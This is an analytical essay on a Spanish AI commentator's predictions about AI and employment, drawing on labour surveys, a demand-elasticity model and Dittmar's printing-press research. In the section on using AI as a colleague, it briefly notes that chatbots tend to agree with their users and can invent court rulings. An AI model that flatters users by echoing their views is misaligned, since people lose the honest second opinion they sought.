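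Even so, two years is very little time for what Hernández predicted. For everyone who isn't fluent with AI to be out of the labour market by November 2028, Spanish employers would have to dismiss large numbers of permanent staff, which is expensive, or persuade them to leave. Genbeta paraphrases him more modestly, as saying that people who can't use AI will find it hard to get hired, except in jobs that don't involve a computer. This is much more plausible and fits the American and French pattern, in which the change shows up first in hiring. It is also less alarming for a 50-year-old with a permanent contract than the prediction that made the news.

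### The boss who rejects AI

Two of Hernández's remarks about bosses seem to contradict each other. He said on Sabat's podcast that you still have a job because your boss knows little about AI. But he told Morales that you are more likely to lose your job because your boss is an AI "denier" than because your boss favours AI. He said the layoffs will happen at companies that didn't know how to apply AI.

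The two remarks are compatible if they refer to different periods. A boss who ignores AI won't replace anyone with it this year. But if a rival uses it to work faster and charge less, the boss may lose customers and have to lay people off anyway. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly customers switch. A notary's office or a public agency can stay slow for a long time, probably longer than an online shop can.

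There is some evidence that companies that adopt AI do better. In a May 2026 note on a survey of euro-area companies, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, but it found no clear pattern in construction and trade. These are expectations, however, and a thriving company can more easily afford both new software and new staff. The October study by Bergeaud and colleagues looked at actual employment and found no significant difference for intensive users.

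The French firms that Genre and Parpais questioned expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Hernández may still be right that a boss who refuses to use AI is bad for the staff in the long run. But to support his stronger claim, that such a boss is the greater danger, he would need figures comparing layoffs at similar companies that did and didn't adopt AI, and he gave Morales none.

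### One fluent person doing the work of several

Suppose all ten translators in an office become fluent with AI, and each can now do three times as much work. If the office gets no more work than before, it needs only three or four of them. Fluency with AI would then help some keep their jobs only by making the others unnecessary.

The office might get more work, however, because cheaper translation attracts new customers. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. In a simple case, where wages are the only cost and customers receive the whole saving, making each worker $k$ times as productive multiplies the number of jobs by

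$$k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With $k = 3$, the ten jobs become about six if the elasticity is 0.5 and about seventeen if it is 1.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that higher productivity can reduce or increase employment in an occupation, depending partly on how demand responds.

The second outcome requires prices to fall, but the French firms surveyed by Genre and Parpais don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If companies keep the savings, customers have no new reason to buy more, and the extra jobs have to come from other sources, such as better quality or new services. The same firms expect only a moderate loss of jobs, so they evidently don't plan for each employee to do the work of three soon.

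Fluency therefore helps a worker compete with colleagues, but it can't guarantee enough jobs for all of them. It also becomes less valuable as more workers acquire it, just as nobody gets promoted for using a spreadsheet in an office where everyone can.

Skill with AI tools may not be enough to protect workers. People aged 22 to 25 are hardly the least comfortable with these tools, yet they are the group with the 19% gap and have lost the most ground so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on what people learn through practice and mentoring. A new accountant who is excellent with AI agents still lacks the knowledge that comes from practice and mentoring, and needs a first job to acquire it.

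## What he tells workers, companies and governments to do

Hernández advises 20-year-olds to be ready to change direction. In October 2026 he told Morales that they shouldn't let what they have already invested in their studies slow them down, comparing it to a backpack. He was thinking of people who studied programming because adults had told them it was the future. "They're right, we've screwed them," he said, but he thinks being angry about it won't help them.

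Economists call this kind of investment a sunk cost. Three years spent on a degree are gone whether or not the student continues, so the choice should depend on what each option offers from now on. But the student still has what they learned. Someone who can program can read an AI agent's code and notice that it doesn't do what the customer wanted. That is a good reason to look for work close to programming before starting over.

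Hernández tells 45-year-olds not to ignore AI, and suggests they ask how it affects them and how they can benefit from it. A bookkeeper could answer the first question by listing a week's tasks and trying each one with AI. The second is harder to answer, because the employer, rather than the bookkeeper, may benefit from the time saved.

Hernández's reason for not studying why the technology works is that it will work differently tomorrow. That is true of many details, but tools also change quickly, so the same argument counts against spending months mastering one of them. Some knowledge of why the technology works also lasts longer than knowledge of a tool's menus and tricks. For example, a language model learns to produce text that plausibly follows the text before it, which helps explain why it can cite a court ruling that doesn't exist. A lawyer who understands this knows which parts of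 an answer to check.

### A colleague instead of a search engine

On the Roca Project podcast, according to El Cronista, Hernández said that most people use ChatGPT to look things up as if it were Google. He called this "the biggest mistake" because AI sometimes makes things up. He recommended treating it as a colleague or even a co-founder, and rejected the usual comparison with an intern because an intern takes orders. He considered it most valuable for brainstorming and testing ideas, on the principle that four eyes see more than two.

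A second opinion helps only if it adds something the first one missed. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone who asks whether a business idea is good may just hear their own view repeated. Asking for the best reasons the idea would fail is usually more informative.

In September 2026 he gave Tecnalia the example of asking an AI to research a subject, read dozens of sources and write a report on whether some software or an investment suits you. That sounds much more like looking things up. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the AI opens real sources that the user can check, instead of answering from memory. His earlier advice that the point was not to delegate tasks is harder to reconcile with his enthusiasm for agents, which exist to take tasks on. The podcast remarks are probably the older ones, and advice about a tool should change when the tool does, but this also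 means a course on using AI can quickly go out of date.

### What he tells companies

According to the headline of the Tecnalia interview, the future will belong to whoever directs AI best, not to whoever knows most about it. Hernández said AI was making people more productive and helping them make better-informed decisions. When asked which abilities still depend only on human judgment, he was reluctant to name many that would do so "for ever", because AI keeps encroaching on the abilities people mark off as exclusively human.

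This makes the headline less comforting, since directing AI is also an ability and he gives no reason why only people should continue to have it. A company that believes him would do better to test every few months which jobs only people can do than to reorganize around a fixed list.

That same month, he spoke to small firms in Mendoza about productivity and agents, Sbrocco reported. A small firm can adopt AI faster than a bank because the owner can decide in an afternoon. It is also less likely to have someone checking for an agent's mistakes, such as sending customers the wrong invoices.

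Hernández addressed his warning about bosses who reject AI to employees who think that hiding it from the boss will protect them. But his other remark about bosses, which Genbeta reported, implies that a better-informed boss would replace those employees, so they have a good reason not to mention that they finish a day's work by noon. Companies that want to learn what their staff can do with AI therefore have to make it safe for staff to tell them, for example by promising that nobody will lose their job for reporting that they saved time.

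### The printing press

Hernández compares AI with printing to argue that nobody can avoid it. In Morales's account, the cities that adopted the press first grew 60% faster than the others, but every city adopted it in the end. Morales credits the 60% figure to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar. Hernández concluded that you can go first and have a competitive advantage, or go later "dragged along by the tide".

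The figure comes from *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011), which found that European cities that had a press before 1500 grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Morales leaves out the words "otherwise similar". The percentage compares growth rates, so a city that grew by 16% in a century would have grown 60% faster than one that grew by 10%.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. Dittmar measured growth as

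$$\ln\left(\frac{P_{1600}}{P_{1500}}\right)$$

where $P$ is a city's population. In a comparison that allowed for things like ports, universities and initial size, printing cities were ahead by 0.19. Since $e^{0.19} \approx 1.21$, they were about 21% larger by 1600 than they would otherwise have been.

Printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed the press. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast the metal type, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no significant link with growth. This method gave a much larger estimate of 0.58, or nearly 80%, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling in size. The result is fairly convincing evidence that printing helped cities grow, but the exact percentage is very uncertain.

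Most of the benefit went to ports. In other cities, early printing brought only a small advantage, which could easily be chance. Dittmar attributes this to printed manuals of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which were most useful to merchants with cheap water transport. This suggests that going first helps a company when it already has something the technology makes more valuable, such as customers it can't serve fast enough.

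#### What city growth can say about workers

Dittmar counted inhabitants and had no figures for income per person in each city. More people died in these cities than were born there, so they grew through migration. A city could therefore double in size while its scribes lost their living, and the population figures would not show the loss. Dittmar does report that, in the few cities with wage records, the gap between skilled and unskilled wages widened after presses arrived, which suggests that the gains were not shared equally.

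Scribes did not resist the printing press, according to Dittmar's column *Information technology and economic change*, a shorter account of the same research. Perhaps many found other work in a growing book trade, or perhaps they were too few to make trouble, but neither explanation would help much in predicting what happens to a payroll clerk in 2028.

The study gives one reason for optimism, because Dittmar argues that cities with printing presses did not grow by slowing the growth of others. In Hernández's own story, by contrast, he planned to use AI to take work from other photographers. If AI's effects are more like those Dittmar describes, late adopters may fall behind without becoming worse off than before.

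#### Whether the early lead lasts

Printers favoured large cities, which usually grew slowly. Once Dittmar allowed for this and other differences, the printing cities' lead rose from about 21% in 1600 to about 35% in 1800. Without these adjustments, the lead shrank from 20 percentage points over 1500–1600 to 7 over 1500–1800. Most of the adjusted lead came in the first century, and the early adopters kept it, which supports Hernández.

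The reasons they kept it are less encouraging for anyone adopting AI now. Books were heavy, damp ruined them, and carrying them about 360 kilometres from Lyon to Poitiers added about 20% to the price. Printers' workshops brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together, and attracted paper mills and translators. The method of casting type stayed partly secret for almost a century. An AI subscription, by contrast, works as well in Mendoza as in Madrid, and a competitor can buy the same one at any time.

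Individual printing firms could have an advantage too, though it was fragile. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth*, a study of more than 7,000 firms, found that when an owner-manager died early, the firm's output fell sharply and new competitors entered the city's market. This suggests that an established printer could keep rivals out, and that much of its advantage depended on the person running the shop. A company that adopts AI early might likewise keep an advantage through what its people learn and the customers they win, but the software alone is unlikely to provide a lasting one.

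### What he asks of governments

Hernández is much less specific about what governments should do. According to Hadad, he warned in November 2026 about a lack of regulation and ever faster development. It is hard to find a particular law, tax or benefit that he wants, or specific terms for a slowdown. Spain is subject to the European Union's AI Act, so anyone who complains about missing regulation there needs to say what that law leaves out.

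His forecasts would justify large demands. If everyone in Spain who isn't fluent in AI were out of the labour market by late 2028, many would need an income for years, but Spain's contributory unemployment benefit lasts two years at most. Training would help only if there were jobs afterwards. The evidence so far points to fewer openings for young people, which is a stronger reason to subsidize first jobs and apprenticeships than to send the whole workforce on courses.

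Hernández's advice to the 20-year-old leaves the individual to cope with a poor educational choice that adults recommended. He doesn't tell education ministries what schools should teach instead. This is a serious gap, because a 12-year-old can't yet follow his advice on getting ahead at work, and AI tools will have changed by the time the child starts work.

#### Latin America and Europe

According to the subheading of Morales's interview, Hernández sees Latin America as more awake than Europe. He had spoken at the Mendoza summit the month before, which may have influenced his view, since people who attend an AI summit are likely to be more alert to AI than the general public on either continent.

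In an interview with the news agency AFP that Jalisco TV published, Adriana Noreña, Google's vice-president for Spanish-speaking Latin America, said that 48% of people and 56% of companies in Latin America were using AI, about the same as in Europe, but that few had training in it. Google sells AI, so it has reason to describe the market as promising.

Latin Americans may well be keener on AI than Europeans, but they may still end up depending on technology that others own. TeleSemana's *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026) describes the latest Latin American AI index, which the United Nations' regional economic commission, CEPAL, produces with the Chilean research centre CENIA. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay lead the region. Most countries now have an AI strategy but lack the budget to carry it out, and gaps remain in computing power and in the law.

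### Adopting fast and developing slowly

Hernández urges people to adopt AI before everyone else, but he also warns that its development is moving too fast. DES-SHOW nevertheless presented him to business leaders as having a balanced view of AI's benefits and risks.

The two positions can be consistent. A photographer who thinks AI is arriving too quickly still loses customers by being the only one to refuse it. Their refusal would also barely slow AI, whereas a rule that binds every developer could slow it a great deal. A government could also encourage people to use today's models while restricting the development of more powerful ones.

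This defence works only if he also pushes for the common rule. Otherwise, his audience hears precise instructions for adopting AI and only a general worry about where it leads. Widespread adoption also earns money for the companies racing ahead, although one popularizer contributes little to that.

Hernández's image of AI as a tide adds to the problem, because there is little point in asking governments to hold back something that can't be stopped. Printing did spread almost unregulated, but governments have held back other technologies, including human cloning. Hernández also expects AI to make every disease treatable within ten years, which gives him a reason to hesitate over a slowdown that would delay cures.

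He leaves out a warning from the history of printing, which is that a technology can be well worth adopting and still do great damage that its early adopters never intended. Presses helped spread the Reformation, and Dittmar suggests that the religious wars that followed may have cancelled some of the economic gains. In the Netherlands, which saw fighting through much of the sixteenth century, the printing cities grew more slowly than the rest.

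### Selling the training he recommends

Hernández teaches AI courses and advises companies, so he gains when people believe they urgently need to learn AI. A direct reply from him to this objection is hard to find. The closest is his account of selling his cameras, which suggests that he followed his own advice. That is some evidence that he believes his forecast, though the forecast could still be wrong.

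Hernández charges for his courses, which gives him a commercial interest in claiming that Spanish employers will turn away people who can't use AI. That interest doesn't make the claim false, because its truth depends on what employers do.

His interest does affect how much his word alone should count. Let $T$ mean that the forecast is true and $S$ that he makes it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}$$

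If someone who sells courses would make the forecast 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the odds that it is true by only an eighth. Payroll records and hiring figures don't have this problem, so they deserve far more weight than Hernández's confidence.

His commercial interest is most likely to influence the deadline he gives, because "within two years" sells a course better than "at some point in your career", even when both are honest guesses. But some of what he says is bad for business. He directs a master's course in AI, yet he tells people that studying why AI works is a waste of time, and his two questions for a 45-year-old are free to ask.
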